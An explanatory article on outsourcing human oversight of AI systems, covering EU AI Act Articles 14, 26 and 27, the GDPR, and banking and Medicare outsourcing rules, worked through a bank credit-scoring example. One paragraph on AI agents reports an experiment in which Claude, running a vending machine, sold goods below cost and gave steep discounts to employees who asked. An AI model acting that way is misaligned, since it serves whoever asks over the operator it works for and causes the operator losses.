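# Outsourcing the oversight of AI systems: what can be delegated, who stays responsible, and what employers owe the overseers

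## Who oversees an AI system, and what outsourcing that work means

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means monitoring an AI system in use and intervening to reduce the risk of harm. Banks, employers, hospitals and transport companies use AI systems to help decide who gets a loan or a job interview, what a brain scan shows, and when a vehicle should stop. These systems make mistakes, so laws and company policies often require a person who can notice and correct them. Some organisations outsource this work by hiring another firm to supply the reviewers or to examine the system and report on it.

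Researchers have not settled on one definition of oversight. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) give a detailed one in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework that grew out of a seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany. They treat oversight as a deliberate activity, so an organisation has to assign it to particular people and train them. Those people monitor the system by comparing its behaviour with a benchmark, such as a performance threshold or a legal standard. They also intervene, which can mean anything from correcting one output to halting the system or sending it back for retraining. Gaube and colleagues consider oversight effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe, so having a person present is not enough.

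*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) lists four things an overseer needs. An overseer must have the means to intervene (causal power) and enough knowledge to recognise a problem (epistemic access). The overseer must also be in a fit state to work, for instance not exhausted (self-control), and must want to do the job properly (fitting intentions). Outsourcing can weaken any of these, because another company hires the overseers, sets their hours and decides what they see.

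### The parties

Suppose a bank has bought a credit-scoring system from a software company. The system runs around the clock and scores 12,000 loan applications a day. The bank has hired an outside firm to review the scores, and a separate audit firm examines the system and the bank's safeguards once a year. Spending five minutes reviewing each application would take 1,000 working hours a day, or 125 people on eight-hour shifts.

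Under the EU AI Act's definitions, set out in the European Commission's *Article 3*, the software company is the provider, the organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The bank is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. A bank that built its own scoring system and put it into service under its own name would be both.

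CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking and financial law, reads the words "under its own authority" as a test of control. A customer who types questions into a bank's chatbot only benefits from its results, while the bank controls how it responds and is therefore likely to be the deployer. By the same reasoning, the lending bank remains a deployer when an outside company reviews its scores, as long as the bank controls how the system is used.

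An overseer is a person assigned to monitor an AI system and to correct, override or stop it. Overriding means replacing or disregarding the system's output. The overseer need not be an employee of the bank. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, summarises a talk in which the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg said that overseers under the AI Act can be employees who use the system in their work or external third parties. The recitals of the European Union's July 2026 amendment to the Act, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, call for measures to support AI literacy both among staff and among other people who operate AI systems on the organisation's behalf.

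The firm that supplies the bank's reviewers is an oversight contractor. The audit firm is an external auditor, which examines and reports on an AI system or an organisation's safeguards but does not run them.

Overseers also differ from ordinary users. A loan officer who reads a score and decides on the loan is using the system, and somebody else may be responsible for catching its failures. Ditz, Lazar and colleagues make this distinction in *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025). One person can hold both roles. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a radiologist who works with a diagnostic tool, overrides its mistakes and reports the pattern to others. If a deployer leaves the roles undefined, its loan officers and the contractor may each assume the other is catching errors.

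Credit scoring is a high-risk use under the AI Act, the strictest category short of a ban. The provider of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it, and the deployer must assign competent people to do so (Laux and Ruschemeier, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, 2025). The 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*.

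### Three layers of oversight

Gaube and colleagues argue that effective oversight of an AI system often needs at least three layers. Real-time oversight covers single outputs and is meant to stop bad ones before they do harm. Systemic oversight involves reviewing many outputs together, often over days or weeks, and changing the system or how people work with it. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual obligations.

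Their hiring example shows why one layer cannot replace the others. An AI system transcribes recorded job interviews and gives each applicant a suitability score from 0 to 100 percent. Poor audio causes transcription errors, which can lower the score, and the errors are worse when the applicant's first language is not English. A hiring manager provides the real-time layer by checking the audio quality and word error rate for each applicant and ignoring scores that look unreliable. A technician provides the systemic layer by watching whether scores shift for particular groups, and can stop the scoring module. Compliance officers decide whether the problems that reach them are fairness problems, and can also stop the module. All of them report to one another.

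At the bank, the layers would look like this:

| Layer | What the overseer watches | A task at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Single scores, before the bank acts on them | A reviewer notices that the system has misread an applicant's income, and overrides the score before the refusal goes out |
| Systemic | Patterns across many scores | An analyst finds that women's scores have fallen since spring although their repayment record has not changed, and asks for retraining |
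| Compliance | Reports and complaints, set against legal and contractual duties | A compliance officer concludes that the pattern may be unlawful discrimination, and orders the bank to stop using the scores until someone has fixed it |

The reviewer looking at one application cannot see the fall in women's scores, and the analyst usually sees it too late to help an applicant the bank has already refused. If the bank outsources only the real-time layer, a reviewer who suspects a problem has to report it to another company before anyone can test the suspicion against the wider data. The contract therefore has to include a reporting line, which a single employer could set up with an internal instruction.

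The framework is a way of organising oversight work, and the evidence for it is still thin. Teams of co-authors tested whether its template was workable and useful by applying it to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave a problem to the other. This was useful to find on paper, but the teams did not measure whether organisations with all three layers cause less harm.

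### Doing the oversight and checking it

Companies that outsource "oversight" may be buying either of two different services. One is the oversight itself. Case reviewers at a contractor do this when they read loan files, as do content moderators when they correct the decisions of a social network's automated filters, and remote operators when they oversee driverless vehicles. A working group at the Dagstuhl seminar examined an arrangement in which one person oversees a fleet from a distance. The vehicles refer critical situations to that person but make the most time-critical decisions automatically.

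The other service is an examination of the system, or of the people and procedures around it. External auditors and evaluators sell this service, as do conformity assessment bodies under EU law, which test, certify and inspect as third parties. They deliver a report or a certificate and take no part in the system's decisions.

The vocabulary makes oversight and auditing easy to confuse. Langer and colleagues report that a working group counted auditors among "non-run-time overseers". The compliance layer also sounds like an audit, but a compliance officer in the hiring example can stop the system, while an external auditor can only report what is wrong with it.

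A deployer that buys an audit in place of reviewers has nobody to stop a bad decision when it is made. Suppose a software update at the bank introduces a fault the day after the annual audit, and the fault makes one score in 200 wrong. That would affect 60 applicants a day, and nearly 22,000 before the auditors return and may identify the fault. A reviewer with the power to override scores could have helped some of those applicants at the time, and an analyst watching the daily pattern could have noticed the fault early and prevented further errors.

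The opposite mistake is to treat the reviewers' work as proof that the system is sound. The bank pays the contractor, chooses whether to renew its contract and probably wants fast decisions. If reviewers override only one score in a hundred, the system may be very good, or the reviewers may be accepting whatever it produces, a tendency known as automation bias. The contractor has a commercial interest in the first explanation. To find out which is true, someone independent of the bank and the contractor has to decide a sample of the files afresh.

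Payment terms can worsen this conflict. In the US, technology companies help decide whether certain treatments qualify for payment under Medicare, the public health insurance scheme mainly for older people. They do this through WISeR, a programme run by CMS, the agency in charge of Medicare. The companies use tools such as AI to assess medical necessity and must employ qualified clinicians to validate the results, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *CMS Launches WISeR Model to Curb Medicare Overuse* (2025). They earn a share of the savings. For claims submitted without prior approval, CMS's *WISeR Payment Methodology* ties the company's payment to reviews that end in a denied claim. CMS calculates the payment by taking the amount Medicare would have paid and applying a discount, a payment rate and an adjustment for the company's accuracy and timeliness.

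So the clinician who checks the AI system works for a company that can earn money when a claim is denied. The accuracy adjustment creates an opposing incentive, and the American College of Physicians' *CMS Introduces Prior Authorization Model That Incorporates Artificial Intelligence in the Process* (2025) reports that the agency has said licensed clinicians will make the final decisions. The College, a doctors' organisation, still warned of unintended consequences. The payment formula isn't evidence that clinicians turn down sound claims, but it is a reason not to count their approval of the AI system's findings as an independent check.

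### Why organisations outsource, and what they risk

Needing 125 reviewers a day gives the bank an obvious reason to look for a cheaper supplier. A system that scores overnight also needs reviewers on night shifts, and a contractor with several clients can spread those shifts and training across them. Cost has also been a motive for outsourcing content moderation. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, notes that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has tried to save money by using moderation teams in Kenya.

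A company that outsources work to save money may later automate it. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would use more advanced AI for content enforcement over the next few years, and the Irish broadcaster RTÉ quoted its plan to "reduce our reliance on third-party vendors". By June, AI was doing half of the company's content review, according to *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026). In November, Harrison Dupré relayed complaints from Meta employees, first published in the *Guardian*, that the AI systems missed nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and that "skeleton teams" were left to deal with the results. Meta replied that in its latest tests the new systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10 percent more violations. Both accounts could be true, because the average can improve while decisions in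 a smaller language get worse. A company most needs overseers who speak the language for those decisions.

Expertise is a better reason to outsource oversight. Overseers are typically either experts in the subject, such as credit or medicine, or people specially trained to detect AI failures, and a mid-sized deployer may have too few of both. CMS's call for applications, the *WISeR Model RFA*, asked for companies with experience of managing prior authorisation for other payers. Independence is also a good reason, but mainly for buying an audit, because a contractor that reviews the bank's scores every day on the bank's instructions has little independence.

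One drawback of outsourcing oversight is the overseer's distance from the situation. The Dagstuhl group that studied driverless vehicles listed the difficulty of understanding a situation from afar with limited information. It recommended giving the remote overseer the vehicle's type and location, the reason for the request and the possible courses of action before any takeover. A loan reviewer has more time but a similar problem. The reviewer sees a file and a score, and may never hear the applicant's complaint or learn whether the loan was repaid. Without that feedback, reviewers struggle to tell which of their overrides were right.

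Outsourcing can also reduce a reviewer's authority. A bank may be more willing to let outsiders flag a doubtful score than change it. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the agency to do so, and creates an illusion of control. A reviewer who can only flag a score depends on someone at the bank reading the flag before the refusal goes out, and at 500 applications an hour, the bank may have no one doing that.

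The slowest loss from outsourcing oversight is knowledge. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that people stay competent to oversee AI through practice, and that AI now does the work that gave them that practice. Gaube and colleagues raise the same concern about expertise, citing research on doctors who perform colonoscopies with AI assistance. Both sources discuss the use of AI rather than outsourcing, but the argument applies fairly directly to outsourcing too. If the contractor's staff handled every difficult file for five years, the bank's own credit officers would have no recent practice with such files, and the bank would struggle to take the work back or even to tell whether the contractor was doing it well.

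## Which oversight tasks the law lets an organisation hand over

The EU AI Act has no article on outsourcing human oversight. Whether the bank may let a contractor review scores or switch the system off depends on what Articles 14 and 26 require of the people who oversee a high-risk system. Those articles rule out some arrangements but allow many others, including some in which the overseers would catch few mistakes, so a deployer also has to ask whether outside overseers could do the job well.

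### What the provider and the deployer must each do

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system for effective oversight. This oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The software company can build some measures into the system, such as an automatic hold on doubtful scores, and leave others to the bank, such as a manual check whenever an applicant's income data are missing.

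The current text of the AI Act, reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lists what overseers must be able to do. They need to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for faults, stay aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to bring the system to a safe halt. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so the details vary from system to system.

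Article 26 applies to the deployer (full text in the European Commission's *Article 26*). Under paragraph 2, the bank must assign oversight to "natural persons who have the necessary competence, training and authority", and must support them. Paragraph 3 leaves the bank free to organise its own resources and activities when it carries out the oversight measures that the provider has indicated. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* traces the Act's emphasis on providers to EU product safety law. Lawmakers discussed moving much of the responsibility for oversight to deployers, but the final Article 14 does not do so.

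Krzysztof Wojdyło, a lawyer at the Polish firm Wardyński & Partners, argues in In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems* that deployers must have oversight, even though Article 26(2), read literally, governs only whom they assign to it. He reasons that deployers must follow the provider's instructions, which must describe the oversight measures. He adds that some deployers must also describe their oversight in a fundamental rights assessment, which would make little sense if oversight were optional. He reads Article 26(3) as giving deployers flexibility in how they arrange oversight but no right to go without it. On his reading, the bank could use a contractor's reviewers in place of its own, but it would still need someone to do the reviewing.

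### Why the overseers can be outsiders

"Natural persons" is a legal term for human beings, and Article 26(2) does not require them to be employees. The drafters used narrower wording elsewhere, such as in Article 17, which requires providers to set out the responsibilities of management and "other staff". The AI literacy duty in Article 4 extends to "other persons" working on a deployer's behalf, so lawmakers evidently expected outsiders to do some of this work. They also restricted subcontracting where they wanted to. Article 33 sets conditions for notified bodies, the organisations that certify some high-risk systems, when they subcontract parts of an assessment, but deployers that outsource oversight face no equivalent conditions.

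Langer and colleagues record Anne Lauber-Rönsberg's view that overseers may be external third parties, which fits this wording. Her statement comes from a short summary of a talk and gives no argument, so the Act's wording is better evidence.

There is little evidence that the law bars a contractor's employees from doing oversight work. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a formal model of penalties and oversight, paraphrases Article 26 as requiring "competent and trained staff", but the phrase occurs in a brief summary of the law, not in an argument about outsourcing. A more serious objection is that "its own resources" in Article 26(3) could be read strictly to mean the deployer's own employees. That reading is weak, because the paragraph preserves a freedom and imposes no limit, and because a bank that pays a contractor is also using its own resources in the ordinary sense.

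The provider itself might oversee the system. A compliance checklist in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) suggests that the developer, the recruiter or another designated role could be responsible for human oversight. By the same logic, the bank could hire the software company to review the scores, but the company's reviewers would then have to report faults in their own employer's product.

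### What the law rules out

An overseer has to be human. Wojdyło accepts that software may help, for instance by flagging suspicious cases, but it cannot replace a person's own awareness of what the system is doing. On Wojdyło's reading, if the contractor ran a second AI model over the bank's files and had one employee approve the results in bulk, the bank would not have human oversight, even if the contract called it that.

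Oversight must also take place while the system is in use, and the overseer must be able to intervene, as Lauber-Rönsberg said in her talk. An annual audit does not meet these requirements.

How early and how often an overseer must check the outputs is less settled. Wojdyło offers one possible interpretation, which depends on whether the deployer can undo the output. He imagines an AI system that monitors several thousand students during an exam and removes anyone it catches misbehaving. A removed student has lost the chance to take the exam, so a person has to consider each case before the system acts. Where the deployer can reverse an output, he thinks it may be enough to review decisions afterwards, and only those that people challenge, though he recommends testing a sample of the rest.

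The bank would need about seven reviewers, working 50 hours a day between them, to check 600 scores a day, or one in twenty. Checking every score would take 125 reviewers. A sample may be enough because the bank can reopen a refused application, although winning an appeal would not recover a house that the applicant lost because the loan came too late.

The strictest rule covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage against a database. Under Article 14(5), the deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Both people could work for a contractor, but a second reviewer who simply accepts a colleague's answer has not verified the match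 separately.

### When the duties start, and what guidance exists

These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment of July 2026, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring, hiring and the other uses listed in the Act's Annex III. For AI systems in regulated products such as machinery and toys, the duties now start on 2 August 2028.

Osborne Clarke's text shows that the Act will also exempt high-risk systems already on the market or in service at the start date, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If the bank's system is in service before December 2027 and its design stays much the same, Articles 14 and 26 may not bind the bank or its supplier for years. The AI literacy duty in Article 4 already applies and covers the contractor's reviewers, but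 the amendment now requires deployers only to support the development of AI literacy, where before they had to do their best to ensure a sufficient level.

Late technical standards were one reason for the delay, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. A provider that follows an official EU standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. By October, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared, and it covered quality management for providers.

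Guidance on Article 26 was also missing as of mid-2026. In a notice republished in EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, the EU's AI Office promised to issue guidelines in 2026 on the obligations of providers and deployers of high-risk systems. In June, VDE, a German engineering association, still described guidance for deployers as forthcoming. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover which systems count as high-risk under Article 6, and its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July, cover Article 50.

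The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that, under the draft classification guidelines, human involvement does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk category. The bank therefore cannot avoid the Act's duties by hiring reviewers. The firm adds that such guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### From four conditions to a test

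The Act requires effective oversight but does not define "effective". In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) define it by the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. In their view, an effective overseer must have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* lists the same four conditions.

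The table lists each condition with the parts of the Act that Sterz and colleagues connect to it. The last column rephrases the condition as a question about outsourcing.

| Condition | What the overseer needs | Nearest provisions in the AI Act | Question for the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Power to change the outcome | Ability to override and stop, Article 14(4); authority, Article 26(2) | Does the contractor's decision take effect without someone at the bank having to act on it? |
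| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the situation and the options | Ability to understand and interpret, Article 14(4); competence and training, Article 26(2) | Will the overseer see enough, and early enough, to recognise a mistake and know the remedy? |
| Self-control | Ability to choose an action and carry it through | Ability to override and stop, awareness of automation bias, Article 14(4) | Do the workload and shifts allow the overseer to concentrate and act? |
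| Fitting intentions | The will to reduce risk, with due regard for other people's interests | Little direct equivalent | Do pay and instructions give the overseer a reason to ignore problems? |

A task is suitable for delegation if the answers to the first three questions are yes and the answer to the last is no. If a task fails this test for a reason the bank can fix, such as reviewers having too little time or poor access to files, the bank should fix it before handing over the task. The bank should keep tasks that depend on knowledge or interests that only it has.

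The Act has no legal equivalent for fitting intentions, which is a particular problem in outsourcing. Sterz and colleagues explain that the Act deals with actions, not motives, although its heavy fines encourage compliance. Those fines motivate the bank, but a contractor working on the bank's instructions is not among the "operators" that Article 3 lists, such as providers, deployers and importers, so its motives depend largely on its contract. Article 26 also does not protect overseers from dismissal for overriding a system, whereas the EU's Platform Work Directive does so at companies such as delivery platforms.

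The test, which comes from Sterz and colleagues, is better for identifying a bad arrangement than for proving that another is good enough. This is because they treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much of it a given situation needs. Their framework is also conceptual, and they say that parts of it need considerable empirical research.

### Three tasks at the bank

Reviewing individual scores is the easiest task to hand over. A trained outsider who can see an applicant's income, debts and repayment history can judge most files. Whether the reviewer has causal power may depend on a setting in the bank's software. Reviewers have it if their override changes the decision at once, but those who can only flag a score may have what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option, a choice that makes no real difference.

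The pace of work matters just as much. At five minutes per file, a reviewer handles 96 files in an eight-hour shift. A contractor that allowed one minute per file could do the work with 25 people, but each would have to review 480 files a shift and have little chance of spotting a misread payslip. Paying the contractor per file would encourage this faster pace. Paperwork can also discourage overrides. Sterz and colleagues suggest that overseers who must file a report after each override may leave an output alone if they doubt they could explain the change. The bank can fix all these problems, so it can delegate the task.

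The bank and the contractor need to share the task of suspending the system. If the contractor's staff are the assigned overseers at three in the morning, they need a stop control that works then. If they had to telephone the bank and nobody answered until nine, the system would produce another 3,000 scores. But an unnecessary eight-hour stop would delay 4,000 applications, and the bank knows better than the contractor which customers have deadlines and whether its own staff could take over. A contractor that is paid per file or fears annoying the bank may also be reluctant to stop the system.

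A sensible division would let the contractor's shift supervisor pause the system as soon as agreed warning signs appear. The bank would then decide whether to extend the pause or restart. It cannot leave suspension entirely to the supervisor, because Article 26(5) separately requires deployers to suspend a system they have reason to think presents a risk.

An independent reviewer can measure the error rate by checking sample files, but the bank should decide what rate is acceptable. With 12,000 scores a day, an error rate of 1 percent means 120 wrong scores a day, and 0.1 percent means 12. The bank also has to weigh wrongly refusing a person who would have repaid against lending to one who cannot, and decide what to do if one group's error rate is much higher than the average.

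These choices require knowledge of the bank's lending policy and legal duties, and a judgement about which harms the bank is prepared to answer for. The contractor also has a conflict of interest, because the bank will probably judge the reviewers by how many errors they miss, and a looser limit would make their work look better. Article 27 of the Act also supports leaving these choices to the bank. It requires deployers of credit-scoring systems to assess the risks to affected groups before first use, and to describe their oversight and what they will do if harm occurs. The bank could pay a consultant to draft the assessment, but it would still have to choose the limit.

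### Human involvement under the GDPR

The bank must also comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which the AI Act leaves in force. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects. The GDPR's recitals include the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Since the Court of Justice's SCHUFA ruling, a credit score can itself count as the decision if a lender relies on it heavily. To fall outside Article 22, a decision needs meaningful human involvement, which means more than a person passing on the computer's answer.

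*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) explains how this differs from oversight under the AI Act. Article 22 is naturally read as requiring a human in the loop, who forms part of each decision, whereas Article 14 requires a human on the loop, who watches a process that can run without them and steps in when needed. The paper argues that capable monitoring may protect people better than a person who is present at every decision but pays little attention. The argument is conceptual and the paper doesn't measure outcomes, but the bank's figures make it plausible. Seven reviewers who study 600 files properly could find a systematic fault that 25 people skimming all 12,000 would miss.

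A sampling plan that satisfied the AI Act could still break the GDPR. If reviewers examined only 600 files each day, the other 11,400 decisions would involve no human. The bank would need one of the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR, which cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. If it relied on a contract or on consent, it would also have to let applicants obtain human intervention, give their views and contest the result.

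Under the GDPR, applicants have a right to human intervention "on the part of the controller", meaning the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, in this case the bank. A contractor's reviewer acting on the bank's instructions could probably provide it, but this wording ties the reviewer more closely to the bank than the AI Act's "natural persons" does. Under either law, the bank would find it hard to defend using an outside reviewer who could only recommend a change.

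### AI agents and the limits of the test

The delegation test works best when a system produces one output at a time and then waits. AI agents instead pursue a goal through many actions, often with little supervision. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the AI Act's oversight rules suit agents poorly. It describes a 2025 experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. A later version did better at Anthropic, but at the *Wall Street Journal*'s offices it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. Newer models may do better, but the experiment shows that an overseer can struggle to spot a problem when each discount looks harmless and the harm appears only after many sales.

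Suppose the bank replaces its scoring system with an agent that requests documents, compares them with other records, corrects entries and writes to applicants. If each application takes 40 steps, the agent takes 480,000 steps a day. Reviewing each step for five seconds would take more than 80 people working full time, and five seconds is too short to check a payslip. An overseer who opens the file at step 30 may lack epistemic access, because they may not know that the agent misread the applicant's salary at step 4. They may also lack causal power, because the agent may already have sent an email that nobody can recall.

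The law requires effective oversight of high-risk AI systems however fast they run, and *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) points out that this includes agents. One way to meet this requirement is to make the agent wait for human approval before any step that is hard to reverse, such as sending a refusal. Wojdyło accepts that some fast systems may have to become less efficient for oversight to be real. The contractor's staff could give these approvals if they receive a usable record of the agent's earlier steps.

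Another remedy is to plan the oversight before the agent starts. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* describes a cycle of specifying what the agent should do, watching it run and inspecting the results, and suggests that the planning could be part of the deployer's duties under Article 26. The bank would have to decide which records the agent may change, which letters it may send unasked and when it must stop. Like the choice of an acceptable error rate, these decisions depend on the bank's policies and the risks it is willing to take. As the agent works faster, its oversight depends more on limits that the bank has to set itself, and a contractor's reviewers can do less about a badly chosen limit.

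## The duties that stay with the organisation using the system

When the bank hires a contractor to review its credit scores, the bank keeps its legal duties. These are retained duties, meaning that they stay with the deployer even when another firm does the work. Article 26 of the AI Act, in the text that the European Commission publishes, places its obligations on "deployers" and contains no way of transferring them. The contractor can monitor the system, store its records and draft the incident reports, but the bank is in breach if the contractor does any of this badly.

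### What Articles 26 and 27 require of the deployer

The bank must take technical and organisational measures to ensure that people use the system according to the provider's instructions. Suppose the provider warns in those instructions that scores are unreliable for applicants with less than a year of credit history. If the contractor leaves that warning out of its training, its reviewers will accept those scores, and the bank will unknowingly be using the system against the instructions. The bank must also make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose, which reviewers who see one file at a time can't judge.

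The bank must monitor the system as the instructions describe and pass relevant information to the provider. If the system may present a risk, even when everyone follows the instructions, the bank must suspend its use and, without undue delay, inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. After a serious incident, the bank must immediately tell the provider, and then any importer or distributor and the authorities. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination in lending could be one.

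Outsourcing makes these deadlines harder to meet, because the contractor's staff will usually see a problem first. If a reviewer notices on the 2nd of the month that the system misreads one employer's payslips, and the contractor sends its monthly report on the 30th, the system will have produced another 336,000 scores before the bank finds out. Article 26 does not settle whether the contractor's knowledge counts as the bank's. But a bank that chose monthly reports could hardly argue that it was told too late, so it should require the contractor to report suspected problems the same day.

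Deployers must keep the system's automatically generated logs for at least six months, to the extent that they control those logs. Six months is short for a lender, since a borrower may take longer to default. Because the duty covers only logs under the deployer's control, it may barely apply when a supplier holds them. The system's logs may also contain nothing about the reviewers, whose decisions and working times could be recorded in the contractor's own software.

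Some duties concern the people the system affects. The bank must tell loan applicants that it uses a high-risk AI system to make, or help make, decisions about them. Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them at work. The duty to inform workers does not cover a system that scores the bank's customers, but it could cover one that rates the reviewers' performance. If the contractor ran that system under its own authority, it would be the deployer and would have to inform its staff.

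Article 26 also requires deployers to cooperate with the authorities, and to use the information from the provider when they carry out a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR. Public authorities must register, and may not use a high-risk system that is missing from the EU's database.

Article 27 also requires the bank to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment because it uses AI for credit scoring. As adopted in 2024, the duty also applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers that use AI to price life and health insurance. A private company that screens job applicants with AI may therefore have all the duties in Article 26 but not this one. The deployer must describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often, the risks to affected groups, its human oversight, and how it will handle complaints. It must send the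 results to the market surveillance authority.

In similar cases a deployer may rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the provider, but it must update anything that is out of date. If the bank moves the reviews from its staff to a contractor, the description of human oversight changes, so the bank would have to revise its assessment. The software company's assessment would be little help with that part, because the company does not know who will review the scores or how a refused applicant can complain.

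### The special rule for banks

Under Article 26, a financial institution that complies with the internal governance rules in EU financial services law automatically meets the Act's monitoring obligation. It also keeps the system's logs with the records that financial law already requires, so it doesn't have to run two sets of procedures.

The exception refers only to "the monitoring obligation", so it probably does not cover the duties to suspend a risky system and to report incidents, which are separate obligations in the same subparagraph. A bank could argue that it covers them too, but general governance rules do not require a bank to warn the supplier of a faulty AI system, so this reading would leave other users of that system unprotected. The exception does not affect the duties to assign competent overseers and to inform applicants.

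For a bank, the standard for monitoring an oversight contractor comes largely from banking regulation, which covered outsourcing before the AI Act existed.

### How banking and Medicare rules handle outsourcing

The European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that draws up common standards for bank supervision, issued guidelines on outsourcing in 2019. Morrison Foerster's *EBA Publishes Updated Guidelines on Third-Party Risk Management* (2026) reports that the EBA published their replacement on 18 September 2026. The new guidelines cover a wider range of services from outside firms, whether or not they count as outsourcing, but exclude information technology services, which fall under DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance. The new guidelines had no start date when the article appeared on 1 October, and the 2019 version stays in force until they have one. Banks will then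 have two years to adapt existing contracts for their most important functions.

Under the EBA's *Draft Guidelines on the sound management of third-party risk* (2025), published for consultation, a bank's management body (its board and top executives) can never delegate its responsibility to a supplier. The bank must not become an "empty shell", a firm that holds a licence but lacks the substance to deserve it. It must remain able to make and carry out decisions about its business, including the parts a supplier handles.

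Stricter rules apply to "critical or important" functions. These are functions whose failure would materially impair the bank's compliance with financial services law, its financial performance, or the soundness or continuity of its services. Operational tasks of internal control also count, unless the bank's assessment shows that their failure would not weaken its controls. Reviewing 12,000 loan decisions a day would very likely qualify. If the contractor brings its own review software, the bank also has to judge whether that software is a large enough part of the service for DORA to apply instead.

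The American rule, 42 CFR 422.504(i), concerns Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide Medicare cover under contract with CMS. These insurers may delegate work, such as deciding whether to authorise a treatment, to other firms. They keep "ultimate responsibility" for meeting their contracts with CMS, whatever they have arranged with contractors, their subcontractors or related companies.

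| Stage | EBA draft, for banks | Medicare rule, for insurers |
|---|---|---|
| Before the contract | The management body approves a written policy on suppliers and reviews it at least once a year. The bank decides whether the function is critical, assesses the risks and conflicts of interest, and investigates the supplier | The insurer must have enough management capacity to control the work, and a compliance officer of its own |
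| During the contract | A senior manager or a dedicated role oversees suppliers. The bank keeps a register of contracts, monitors performance and makes sure it receives the information it needs | The contract names the delegated tasks and the reporting duties. The insurer monitors the work continuously, and can revoke the delegation or use other agreed remedies if the work is poor |
| After the contract | For a critical function, the bank must be able to move the work to another supplier, take it back, or stop the business that depends on it | The government can inspect the contractor's records for at least ten years |

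The Medicare rules are more specific and require the compliance officer to be an employee of the insurer, its parent company or an affiliate, not of a contractor. That officer reports directly to the insurer's governing body, whose members must know how the compliance programme works. Insurers must also check the credentials of a contractor's medical professionals, or approve the contractor's own checks and keep auditing them. A bank could similarly test a contractor's reviewers before they start, or approve the contractor's entrance test and inspect the results.

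The US health department can collect records directly from an insurer's contractors and subcontractors. An insurer that lets a contractor choose subcontractors must keep the right to approve, suspend or end those arrangements. When a contractor produces data that determine the insurer's payments, both companies must certify that the data are accurate, so neither can say that it relied on the other.

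The EBA draft is stricter about the end of the relationship, because the bank must have a workable way to leave the arrangement before it needs one. Medicare insurers must still have a plan for disruptions and test it every year. The plan must provide for restoring essential functions within 72 hours, including authorising care that a patient needs immediately.

In December 2025, bank supervisors also published an international baseline, the Basel Committee's *Principles for the sound management of third-party risk* (2025), which likewise cover more than traditional outsourcing. Most deployers outside finance and health insurance have no such detailed rules. Futurium's *Outsourcing Arrangements* (2024) applies the "empty shell" principle to companies that outsource AI, but it is a non-binding post on a discussion platform. A retailer that outsources the oversight of its hiring system has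 to work out from Article 26 what it should keep.

### What the bank needs in-house

To carry out the duties it keeps, the bank needs at least one person who understands the scoring system, and preferably several, to cover holidays and resignations. They should know what data the system uses, where the provider expects it to fail and what a normal day's scores look like. When the contractor reports that scores for self-employed applicants have fallen, they have to judge whether the cause is a fault, a weaker economy or a change in who is applying. Without them, the bank could not tell when it had a duty to suspend the system.

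They also need direct access to the system's logs and to the contractor's record of each review. With only a monthly summary, they could check the contractor's arithmetic but not whether its reviewers were exercising good judgement. The full records could show them, for example, that reviewers on the night shift spend 40 seconds on a file, or that one team has not overridden a score for a fortnight.

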